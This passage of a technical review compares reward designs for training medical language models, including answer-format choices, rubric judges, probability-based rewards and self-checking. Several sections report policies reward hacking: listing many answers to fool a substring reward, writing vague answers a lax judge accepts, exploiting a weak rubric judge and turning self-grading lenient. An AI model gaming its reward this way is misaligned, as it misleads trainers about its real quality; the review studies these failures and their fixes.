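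Their remedy is to adjust the weights as training goes on. The software tracks each term's recent average and raises the weight of terms that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics tests and scored out of 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
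| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

With fixed weights, every trained version solved fewer problems than the untrained model, including the one that used GDPO's separate normalisation. Training with adaptive weights raised the number solved above the untrained model's, and it worked better with plain GRPO than with GDPO.

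MediX-R1 is less exposed to this failure because its easy terms carry little weight. A well-formatted wrong answer with the right image tag earns 0.145 of a possible 1.00, compared with two thirds in Yuan and colleagues' equal-weights run. Adaptive weights could backfire in MediX-R1. If the similarity reward lagged because it was rejecting correct paraphrases, the method would raise that reward's weight and push the policy harder towards the reference's wording. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are sound.

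Their results also show that a combined score can be a misleading measure of success. GRPO with equal weights averages 75.4 over accuracy, format and length, compared with 66.8 for GRPO with adaptive weights, even though the model trained with equal weights is 23 points less accurate.

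## How does open-ended training compare with multiple-choice and verifiable-reward training?

The MediX-R1 ablation lists no version trained on multiple-choice questions. The closest comparison is the run that used string matching, also a verifiable reward, which left the model slightly worse overall than before training. String matching therefore looks like a poor reward for free-text medical questions. But the policy might have learned as much or more from the same questions with answer options attached.

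Mullappilly and colleagues could have compared open-ended with multiple-choice training on much of their own data, because almost half of their training questions come from PMC-VQA, which other researchers use as a multiple-choice test. They didn't, so the evidence has to come from other models.

### What a fair comparison needs

When multiple-choice questions lose their options, the policy has to recall an answer instead of recognising it, some questions stop making sense, and a less reliable grader replaces the letter match. A fair comparison therefore requires training the same base model on the same questions with and without options, then testing both trained versions in both formats.

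Adding options to free-form questions is fairly easy. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) took NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with free-form answers, and used GPT-4o to write four wrong options for each problem. Removing options is harder, because many exam questions depend on them. "Which of the following is a fruit?" has a single answer only when the list of options is included. Researchers can drop such questions, which leaves less data for the open-ended run, or have a language model rewrite them, which may change their meaning.

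Comparing these training methods requires tests in both formats because a policy adapts to the format it trains on. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions with either two options or ten. Two-option training raised accuracy by 4.3 points on two-option questions but by only 0.3 on ten-option ones. Ten-option training raised it by 5.3 points on ten-option questions and 1.9 on two-option ones. Training smaller models on two options also biased them toward the letters A and B, even on ten-option tests where every letter was correct equally often. If the number of options matters this much, a multiple-choice test alone can't fairly rank a model trained without options.

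Open-ended tests have their own bias, because they usually store one reference answer when several would be acceptable. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (*Single Answer Is Not Enough*, 2025) trained a model to answer medical questions with ranked lists. They compared its lists for 1,149 exam questions with a longer set of answers that experts had accepted. For 43 questions, the list lacked the official answer but contained another valid one. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, because the model only has to pick the best of the given options.

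### Multiple-choice training on its own

Training with multiple-choice rewards has worked well on multiple-choice tests. Med-RLVR, from Zhang and colleagues, beat supervised training on an outside test even though it learned to give its answer before reasoning. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) introduced AlphaMed, a model trained on public multiple-choice questions with no worked solutions to imitate. On six medical benchmarks, AlphaMed outperformed models given supervised training and then reinforcement learning. On MedXpert, one of the harder benchmarks, it also beat DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading general-purpose models of 2024.

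For medical images, Rui and colleagues credit two earlier models, Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1, with showing that rule-based rewards can improve generalisation. Both trained only on closed questions, which offer a list of options or a statement to verify, so this training did not require them to describe what is wrong in an image. Rui and colleagues add that work of this kind often tests only basic perception, such as recognising the type of image or the part of the body.

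These results show that rewarding a model for matching the correct letter can teach it to choose better among given options, but they provide much less evidence about whether it writes better answers without options.

### The same questions with the options removed

Qiu and colleagues, who used word overlap as a reward, ran several of the comparisons needed here on one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the model's average score on multiple-choice tests.

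| Training questions | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2 |
| Multiple-choice | 69.8 |
| Open-ended | 68.3 |
| Both | 72.4 |
| The multiple-choice questions, rewritten as open-ended | 63.1 |

The mixture scored highest, but it had nearly twice as much data as either single format. A run with twice as many multiple-choice questions would show whether the 2.6-point gain came from mixing formats or from more data.

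The last row is the closest to a matched comparison, and it favours multiple-choice training. Removing the options from the same questions lowered the score by 6.7 points and left the model worse than before training. But training on questions that were open-ended from the start reached 68.3, almost as high as multiple-choice training, so the missing options can't be the whole explanation. Exam questions may be a bad match for a word-overlap reward once their options are removed, because an answer such as "IV NS" has many correct wordings and the reward penalises most of them.

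On open-ended tests, the formats barely differed. Multiple-choice training scored 54.0, and the mixture scored 54.4 when Qiu and colleagues converted the overlap score to pass or fail. A version trained with a reward model scored much higher, at 60.1, but its answers averaged 368 tokens instead of 7. Some of that gain may reflect length, since a longer answer is more likely to include something the grader accepts.

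Qiu and colleagues' results are therefore mainly evidence about word overlap as a reward. They show that open-ended training with a poor grader can do worse than no training, but not how well it would have worked with a judge like MediX-R1's.

Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no such loss. They trained two models on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, with the original options and with three kinds of open-ended conversion. The first two score columns below show averages over four multiple-choice tests: MedQA itself, MedXpertQA and the medical parts of two general benchmarks. Guo and colleagues treat PubMedQA as a short-answer test, but it is barely open-ended because its research questions are answered yes, no or maybe.

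| Training | Qwen2-7B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Qwen2-7B, PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 41.3 | 69.5 | 78.0 |
| Original options | 33.0 | 42.4 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Options deleted | 33.0 | 43.5 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 32.9 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Questions rewritten by a model | 32.7 | 43.4 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
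| Original questions with harder wrong options | 34.8 | 45.5 | 74.0 | 77.6 |

Removing the answer options during training made almost no difference for Qwen but raised Llama's scores by one to one and a half points, even though the multiple-choice tests should favour the version trained with options.

The baseline scores for training with the original options are inconsistent, however. When Guo and colleagues repeated that run three times, the five-test averages were 39.3 for Qwen and 48.6 for Llama, almost the same as the untrained models' scores in the main results (39.4 and 48.6). The single runs with original options scored 40.9 and 49.5. The repeated runs varied by only about 0.25 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, and one set of figures may be mislabeled. If the repeated runs are right, ordinary multiple-choice training gained nothing and the open-ended conversions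 beat it by 1.0 to 2.3 points. If the single runs are right, the conversions scored at most half a point lower, so neither set of figures suggests a large penalty for removing the options.

Guo and colleagues don't say how they scored the short answers during training, so their study can't show which grader avoided the loss that Qiu and colleagues saw.

### Two opposite results with images

The best evidence for open-ended training comes from general vision-language models. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ReVeL, a method for rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones. ReVeL sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, then rewrites and checks each kind differently so that answers stay verifiable where possible. Liu and colleagues rewrote 20,000 questions this way and trained Qwen2.5-VL models on them with GRPO. The models matched multiple-choice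 training on multiple-choice tests and improved accuracy on open questions by about six percentage points.

Multiple-choice training raised scores on multiple-choice tests but harmed open answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to options letting models guess and eliminate answers. They found that performance collapsed when they removed the options or replaced them with "None of the above", and that scores on some benchmarks were up to 20 points higher with options than without.

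*Asking like Socrates* (2025) reports the opposite for a model that interprets satellite and aerial images. With the same data and settings, training on multiple-choice versions of the questions gave consistently better results than free-form training. The reward rose smoothly in the multiple-choice run but oscillated in the free-form run.

A smooth reward curve is weak evidence here, as it was for MediX-R1. The better scores are stronger evidence. But an oscillating reward can come from a noisy grader as easily as from the open format, and the ReVeL result shows that open questions can train a vision-language model well when the grading method suits the answer.

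### Does skill carry over from one format to the other?

Taveekitworachai and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions from the same source in three formats: multiple choice, short answer and ranked list. They also converted the tests into these formats, and a language model graded the short answers and lists. A list counts as correct here if the right answer appears anywhere in it. AlphaMed is included for comparison because it was trained from the same base model on the same multiple-choice questions.

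| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 31.2% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Trained on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Trained on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Trained on lists, with a judge | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the conversion dropped questions that made no sense without their options. Surprisingly, multiple-choice training gave the best short answers, beating the untrained model by three points. Training on short answers made short answers much worse.

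The reward explains most of that failure, because it gave full credit if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the policy's answer. If the reference answer were "ceftriaxone", a reply naming ceftriaxone and four other antibiotics would score as high as one naming ceftriaxone alone. The policy learned to give several answers where one belonged, which the test grader had instructions to penalise. It did the same in lists, where single items often contained several answers, and accuracy fell to 3.6%.

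This exploit was worse than the one in Med-RLVR, because a model that lists every plausible drug has stopped answering the question, while a model that states its letter before reasoning still has to get the letter right. A letter match is safer in this respect because it leaves fewer ways to earn reward for a useless answer.

Multiple-choice training raised the model's score on multiple-choice tests from 13.4% to 39.3%, but telling the untrained model to reason first was enough to raise it to 31.2%. So a good part of what the model learned was probably how to approach and answer such questions.

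Multiple-choice training can transfer badly to short answers. AlphaMed did slightly better than the new multiple-choice model on multiple-choice questions, but only 9.5% of its short answers were correct. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that this may be because AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps or because its reward had no term for format. But lengthening their own training or removing the format reward changed their results little, so the cause remains unclear. Instructing AlphaMed to reason first raised its short-answer score to 24.5%, which means that many of its earlier errors did not come from missing knowledge.

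A model that does better than another on multiple-choice questions can also do better on open-ended ones. *G3PO* (2026) introduces a training method that combines verifiable rewards with preferences between answers. Medical models trained with it did better than GRPO-trained ones on multiple-choice tests. They also did better on 2,242 open medical prompts, a kind neither had trained on. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the average score was 48.1% with G3PO and 45.4% with GRPO. This is limited evidence about training formats because the comparison is between two training methods.

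### A better grader changes the comparison

MediX-R1 relies on combining short answers with a judge. None of the five main models that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained did this, but their list experiments give some idea of how much a judge can matter.

In one of these, the reward was 1 divided by the position of the first item that a judge accepted, so a correct answer in second place earned 0.5. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the trained model's list included the right answer 60.9% of the time. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash left this almost unchanged, at 59.3%, but raised short-answer accuracy from 30.4% to 43.2% and multiple-choice accuracy from 20.5% to 33.1%. The question format stayed the same, yet the gap of about 13 points between these two capable judges is larger than most of the differences between formats in the other studies.

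The judge's instructions mattered even more. With a simplified prompt, the policy learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. Its training reward rose, but its score for ranking the right answer near the top fell from 48.7 to 26.2.

Comparing multiple-choice with open-ended training always means comparing two graders as well. Multiple-choice answers are graded by letter match in every study, but open-ended answers might be graded by word overlap, a search for the reference string or a carefully instructed judge. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, where the questions stayed the same, adding a model-based check to the rule-based grader worked better than the rule alone, though the policy later exploited the fine-tuned version of that check.

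The reward closest to MediX-R1's on exam questions is in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026). The policy gave four answers to each MedQA question. A judge scored them, and a program used UMLS, a large database of medical terms, to measure how many medical concepts each answer shared with the reference. A further term penalised padding and repetition. Training and testing used only the text of the correct answer, not its letter, because a clinician needs "ceftriaxone" and not "B". The paper therefore has no multiple-choice run for comparison. Training collapsed in every configuration with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest base model tested.

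### Keeping the options but making them harder

In Guo and colleagues' table, the best results on multiple-choice tests came from keeping the answer options and improving the wrong ones. The policy first answers each question eight times, which shows which wrong options it tends to choose. A generator model then writes new wrong options, and the method keeps a new one if the policy chooses it more often than the least-chosen existing one. Seven rounds take about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself.

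With Qwen2-7B, multiple-choice training with harder options beat every open-ended conversion by almost two points on the multiple-choice tests and also did best on PubMedQA. With Llama, it led by 1.5 points on the multiple-choice tests but came last on PubMedQA, slightly below the untrained model. Guo and colleagues attribute this PubMedQA result to format, because the converted questions resemble PubMedQA more closely. That is plausible, but format could equally explain the method's lead on the other four tests, which are multiple-choice like its training questions.

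The harder options also made the reward more accurate. In a sample of 200 responses, the share that reached the right letter through flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. In a separate sample, going from two options to ten reduced that share from 24% to 9.5%.

The paper's worked example is less convincing. It starts with a question about a heart murmur that the policy always answered correctly, and ends with three supposedly new wrong options that mislead the policy. But these match the question's original three options word for word. The printed example may contain a mistake, or eight answers per question may be too few to tell a weak option from a strong one.

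Writing new options also brings back a problem that multiple choice is meant to avoid, the need to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For 222 of 5,000 training questions, the generator wrote at least one "wrong" option that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" beside "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues used a language model to catch these. This check happens once, before training, so the policy can't influence it. That is a real advantage over a judge, which the policy could learn to exploit over thousands of training steps.

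Multiple-choice training can also be used for open-ended tasks. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the policy two responses to an open-ended request and asks which is better. The policy reasons and puts A or B in a box, and a simple rule checks the letter. On seven open-ended benchmarks, this method scored about 3.3 points higher on average than training with a reward model. The gain suggests that learning to recognise good answers can help a model write them. However, the method needs pairs in which one response is known to be better, and a random guess is correct half the time.

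### Closed questions first, open ones later

Developers can combine both formats. Rui and colleagues trained MedCCO on 14,379 closed questions and then on 12,996 open ones, and compared this order with training on both kinds together. The scores below are accuracy on closed questions. The in-domain average covers three collections used in training, and the outside average covers five others.

| Training | 3B, in-domain | 3B, outside | 7B, in-domain | 7B, outside |
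|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 47.5 | 68.1 | 48.5 |
| Supervised | 80.3 | 47.3 | 79.2 | 47.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.7 | 49.0 | 77.5 | 49.0 |
| Closed and open together | 75.9 | 51.4 | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| Closed first, then open | 77.6 | 51.9 | 79.5 | 54.2 |

The paper's main claim is that the model in the last row outscores the untrained 7B model by 11.4 points in-domain and 5.7 outside. Almost any training would have produced most of the in-domain gain. Training in stages beat training on everything together in all four columns, but only by 0.5 to 2.0 points.

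How much the open questions contributed depends on what the plain GRPO model was trained on. Rui and colleagues describe it as using both closed and open questions, but its scores on open questions from SLAKE, one of the training collections, suggest otherwise. The 7B version scored 40.2 on word-based measures, the same as before training, while MedCCO scored 65.7. A model rewarded for matching SLAKE's reference answers would surely have improved. However, the plain GRPO model's score on open PathVQA questions did rise, from 17.2 to 27.8, which supports their description.

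If plain GRPO used only closed questions, then adding open-ended ones afterwards improved the 7B model's scores on closed questions by 2.0 points in-domain and 5.2 points out-of-domain. Open-ended training may therefore help with closed questions too, but the added questions also nearly doubled the size of the training set, which could explain some of the improvement. Most of the out-of-domain gain comes from one benchmark, Quilt-VQA, where plain GRPO had scored below the untrained model. The average gain on the other four was 1.7 points.

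Rui and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate stages to a conflict between rewards. They say the 0-or-1 rewards of closed questions produce sharp updates, while the graded scores of open questions produce gentle ones. GRPO's rescaling within each group should remove most of this difference. An imbalance could also arise because closed questions stop affecting training once the policy always gets them right. Open questions continue to affect it, since ten answers to an open question almost always differ slightly in their overlap with the reference. In joint training, open questions could therefore dominate as the policy improves.

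Rui and colleagues did not test the reverse order, so the benefit might come from separating the formats rather than from putting closed questions first. Taveekitworachai and colleagues provide some evidence that the order matters. When they continued training AlphaMed on short answers, its short-answer accuracy rose from 9.5% to 38.4%. The same reward lowered the accuracy of the model with no medical training from 43.2% to 25.2%. Starting with multiple choice seems to have protected the policy from the worst effects of a bad reward, although its final accuracy was still below the untrained model's 43.2%.

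They also argue that multiple-choice training keeps later list training stable. Several other starting models learned to write lists of more than 700 items, while AlphaMed did not. But Qwen2.5-7B, the model AlphaMed was built from, averaged 6 to 17 items per list under the same rewards without any multiple-choice stage. AlphaMed's short lists may therefore come more from its base model than from the order of training.

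## What can score answers when a short reference is not enough?

Most of the open-ended training described so far relies on a short stored answer, which a radiology report or a consultation doesn't have. MediX-R1 shows how far training on short answers carries over to longer ones. Mullappilly and colleagues trained the models only on short answers but also tested them on writing chest X-ray reports. A judge compared each report with a radiologist's and scored it from 0 (completely incorrect) to 5 (perfect or nearly so). The published results use a 0-to-1 scale, on which the models with 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored 0.280, 0.328 and 0.350.

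If that scale comes from dividing by five, the best model averaged 1.75 out of 5, between "poor match" and "weak match" in the judge's instructions. The two larger models still beat every rival tested, including HuatuoGPT-Vision at 0.316 and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma at 0.224. The untrained models have no report score, so it is unclear whether training on short answers helped. When summarising a written report, the three MediX-R1 models scored between 0.746 and 0.786, and the smallest did best. The main difficulty therefore seems to be finding everything in the image, more than writing at length.

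Training a policy to write reports with MediX-R1's reward would probably teach it little. Suppose a radiologist's report lists eight findings, and five sampled reports get seven, six, five, three and two of them right. A strict yes/no judge would reject all five, while the similarity test might accept them all because reports on the same X-ray share a subject and a vocabulary. Each term would then give the best report the same score as the worst. Consultations raise a different problem, since the best reply may be a question to the patient.

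### Scoring against a list of criteria

A *rubric reward* replaces the single verdict with many small ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, used one to train a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on medical conversations. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and each criterion j has a weight w_j between −10 and +10. A judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights:

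R = Σ w_j · m_j,

where m_j is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes, so meeting one costs points. In this invented example, a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent assessment.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs medical care today | +10 | yes | no | yes |
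| Asks how high the temperature is | +5 | no | yes | yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes | yes | no |
| Says the fever is probably harmless | −8 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| Advantage | | +0.55 | −1.40 | +0.85 |

Reply B is friendly but dangerous, and the negative criterion cancels the points it earns for manner. Without that criterion, the reply would score 8. Developers could also award the smaller points only when the reply meets the most important criterion, as with a length reward that depends on correctness.

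ORBIT still has a judge, but the judge uses written criteria instead of a reference answer, and there is no similarity reward. To produce the criteria for a new conversation, the software searches OpenAI's HealthBench for similar cases and for related criteria written by physicians. It gives DeepSeek-R1 the three closest cases and 15 related criteria as examples, and DeepSeek-R1 writes the new criteria. The smallest training set had 2,082 conversations and 25,020 criteria, or about 12 per conversation. The judge during training was Qwen3-30B.

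Wang and colleagues tested the result on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They did not use these conversations to write the rubrics.

| Training conversations | Total | Accuracy | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 24.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| About 2,000 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
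| About 8,000 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 46.7 |
| About 28,000 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 42.1 |

GPT-4.1 itself scored 13.2 on this test, and Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, scored 34.5. The gains are large for a small model and came mostly from completeness, while the communication score fell by 15 points.

The test also matches the training unusually closely, because the rest of HealthBench supplied the examples for the training criteria. The policy was therefore trained on the kind of criteria that the test uses. A consultation test from another source would show how much of the gain is better medical advice. One physician reviewed criteria for 60 conversations on which judges had disagreed strongly and considered 90.7% of those criteria clinically meaningful, which is evidence for the quality of the criteria but not of the replies.

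The quality of the rubric and the quality of the judge both affected training. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored the results, gave the untrained model 7.2. Training with Qwen3-4B as the judge raised the score to 13.6, and training with the larger Qwen3-30B raised it to 17.9. When a model wrote the criteria without retrieved examples, the score reached only 10.7. The main experiments did not include a single yes/no judge or a similarity reward, so they can't show how much the rubric adds to an ordinary judge.

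### How policies overfit a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric through the judge's mistakes or through what the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models.

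With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving. In about a third of the bad verdicts, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. For example, an answer that recommends a drug but omits the dose could pass.

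These results cast some doubt on ORBIT's training judge. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel, and a Qwen3-30B model wrongly accepted 37% of all medical criteria. ORBIT may have used a different version of that model, and its policy still improved according to GPT-4.1, though a longer run could turn out worse.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. The panel compared replies to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

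The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubrics reward, but also more room for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. ORBIT's negative criteria should help, but its loss in communication resembles this pattern.

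Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline and tried to slow it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its HealthBench-Hard replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. To slow the decline, they dropped a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no criterion earned points every time. They dropped the same criteria for all answers in a group to keep the rewards comparable.

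Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peak scores hardly differed on the medical test (31.2% and 31.5%) and differed by 2.3 points on science questions. Stopping training at the peak would therefore give most of the benefit, but only if the developers pay for a better judge to identify the peak.

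Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper way to find it. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead fixes defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the policy's errors.

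### Using the policy's own probabilities

When a reference answer exists but no judge is good enough, the policy can supply the score. The software can calculate how probable the policy finds any given text after a piece of reasoning, and a high probability for the reference suggests that the reasoning led to the right place. Conditional Expectation Reward, or CER, from Xiao and colleagues, extends this idea to differently worded answers. For an answer a and a reference a*, it is

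CER(a) = Σ_j P(a | s_j)·P(a* | s_j) / Σ_j P(a | s_j),

where s_1, s_2 and so on are the solutions that the policy has sampled for the same question. CER is an average of the reference's probability over those solutions, and the solutions most likely to produce answer a count most. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also leads to the reference.

The question about the patient with very high blood sugar has the reference answer "IV NS" and shows the advantage over counting words. The probabilities below are invented.

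| Sampled solution | "IV NS" | "Intravenous normal saline" | "Insulin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, concludes that fluids come first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2, concludes that fluids come first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3, concludes that insulin comes first | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The saline answer, which scored 0 on word overlap, now scores (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.01)/0.61, or 0.44. "Insulin" scores 0.04. In an example from the paper, the reference is 14, and the answers 14, 13 and 94 score 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004.

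CER therefore replaces both the judge and the similarity reward with one number, but it can't correct a policy that confuses two answers. Suppose every sampled solution ends with "this vessel supplies the kidney", and the policy then writes "renal artery" with probability 0.5 and "renal vein" with probability 0.4. If the reference is "renal artery", every term in the average is 0.5, so both answers score 0.5. CER gives answers different scores only when the reference is more probable after some solutions than after others.

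CER also still puts some pressure on the policy to copy the reference. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER over the policy's answers equals the policy's probability of writing the reference word for word. A paraphrase can earn credit, but the average reaches its maximum of 1 only if the policy always uses the reference's wording.

Xiao and colleagues include a direct comparison with a judge. They trained two models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and averaged each model's scores on six tests.

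| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Training time, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 hours |
| Rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 hours |
| Judge trained to check answers | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 hours |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 hours |
| Average of CER and rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | – |

CER beat the judge by 1.0 and 0.5 points but took 17% longer on the smaller model. Using four sampled solutions in the formula instead of 16 cut the time to 55.6 hours and still gave a score of 48.0. All six tests use mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether CER improves longer answers. The comparison also doesn't include a similarity reward.

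Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, dealt more directly with the pressure to copy. They started from an earlier method, RLPR, whose reward is the average probability of the reference's tokens after the policy's reasoning. Call this r*, and let r be the same average for the answer that the policy actually wrote. The difference d is r* − r, or 0 if that is negative. DARL's reward is

R = 0.99·r* + 0.01·d, if d is at most r*/10,

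and 0.99·r* otherwise. The second term is a small bonus for answers that the policy finds slightly less probable than the reference, which the researchers expect to be correct but differently worded.

If the reference is "renal artery" and r* = 0.80, the limit for d is 0.08. An answer of "artery of the kidney" with r = 0.74 has d = 0.06 and earns a reward of 0.7926. Writing the reference itself earns 0.7920, as does an answer with r = 0.60, which is beyond the limit. But the wrong answer "renal vein" with r = 0.74 also earns 0.7926, slightly more than the reference. This is possible because the main term depends only on the reasoning and the reference, not on the written answer. Reasoning that makes the reference probable usually also produces a correct answer, but if the policy reasons well and then writes the wrong word, training reinforces the mistake.

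With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.0 for RLPR and 48.3 for a model trained with a judge. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, DARL scored 46.5 and RLPR 37.0, but the bonus explains only part of that gap. DARL without the bonus should be the same as RLPR, yet on three of these seven tests it averaged 59.2, while RLPR averaged about 52.8 in the main results. Adding the bonus raised DARL's average to 62.6. The bonus therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the nearly 10 points between DARL and RLPR on those three tests, and something else in the runs or the testing must account for the rest.

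The comparison with a judge on those seven tests is also unreliable. Five of the judge-trained model's scores are identical to those of an untrained Llama model, which suggests a copying error. Only one of the seven tests grades long writing. On that test, DARL raised the score from 67.5 to 70.9, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 80.7.

### Letting the policy check itself

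Without either a reference or a separate judge, the policy has to grade its own answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, first split each request into a checklist of K yes/no items. A language model writes the list from the request alone. The basic reward is the share of items that the answer passes:

R = (number of items passed) / K.

Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". If a judge checks each requirement separately and the score is the average of its verdicts, an answer that meets two of the three earns 2/3. Averaging also reduces noise. A single yes/no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25, but if the judge's errors are independent, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six verdicts.

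Dash and colleagues tested this reward with separate judges before attempting self-checking. Their test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can verify, and the starting model, Command R7B, scored 73.9%. This is the most direct comparison between a checklist and a single overall verdict:

| Judge | One overall verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
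| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped the smaller judge but made little difference to the larger one. On a sample of answers, the smaller judge accepted 48% of fully correct answers when it judged each answer as a whole, and 87% of satisfied requirements when it checked them one at a time. It still accepted 28% of the requirements that an answer had failed. Checklists therefore reduce a weak judge's wrongful rejections much more than its wrongful acceptances.

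When a policy judges its own answers, training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, because the same parameters write and grade the answers. A general tendency to say "yes" raises the reward on every item. With a fixed outside judge, the policy has to change its answers to earn more reward. When the policy judged itself without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Keeping the starting model as a fixed judge avoided the collapse but did not improve the policy, which scored 73.8% after 200 steps.

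Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards. In its best version, the policy votes eight times on each item, and the item passes with at least six yes votes. The policy also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. Items with at least six yes votes are used as examples of a pass, and items with three or fewer as examples of a failure. Items with four or five are too uncertain to use. Finally, a penalty lowers the yes votes for items in answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With all three safeguards, the score reached 77.0%.

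That is a gain of 3.1 points, compared with 10 or 11 for the separate judges. The self-checking runs lasted 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would hold for the 400 steps in which the unprotected policy collapsed. The method needs less outside help than a judge reward, but people or a program must still supply the labelled examples. It is unknown whether the method works for medical advice. A program can confirm that a text has three bullet points, but deciding whether a reply gives false reassurance takes knowledge that a small policy may lack.

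### Which signal fits which answers?

The methods differ more in how much extra checking they need than you would expect from their formulas. The table lists the number of extra checks for each sampled answer, assuming 12 criteria for a rubric, 16 sampled solutions for CER, and six items with eight votes for self-checking.

| Signal | Suitable answers | What developers need first | Checks per answer |
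|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and similarity | short, with one correct meaning | a reliable reference | one verdict, one cosine |
| Rubric | consultations, reports, advice | good criteria and a strong judge | 12 verdicts, possibly in one call |
| CER | short, in fields without a good judge | a reliable reference and a policy that is sometimes right | up to 17 probability calculations |
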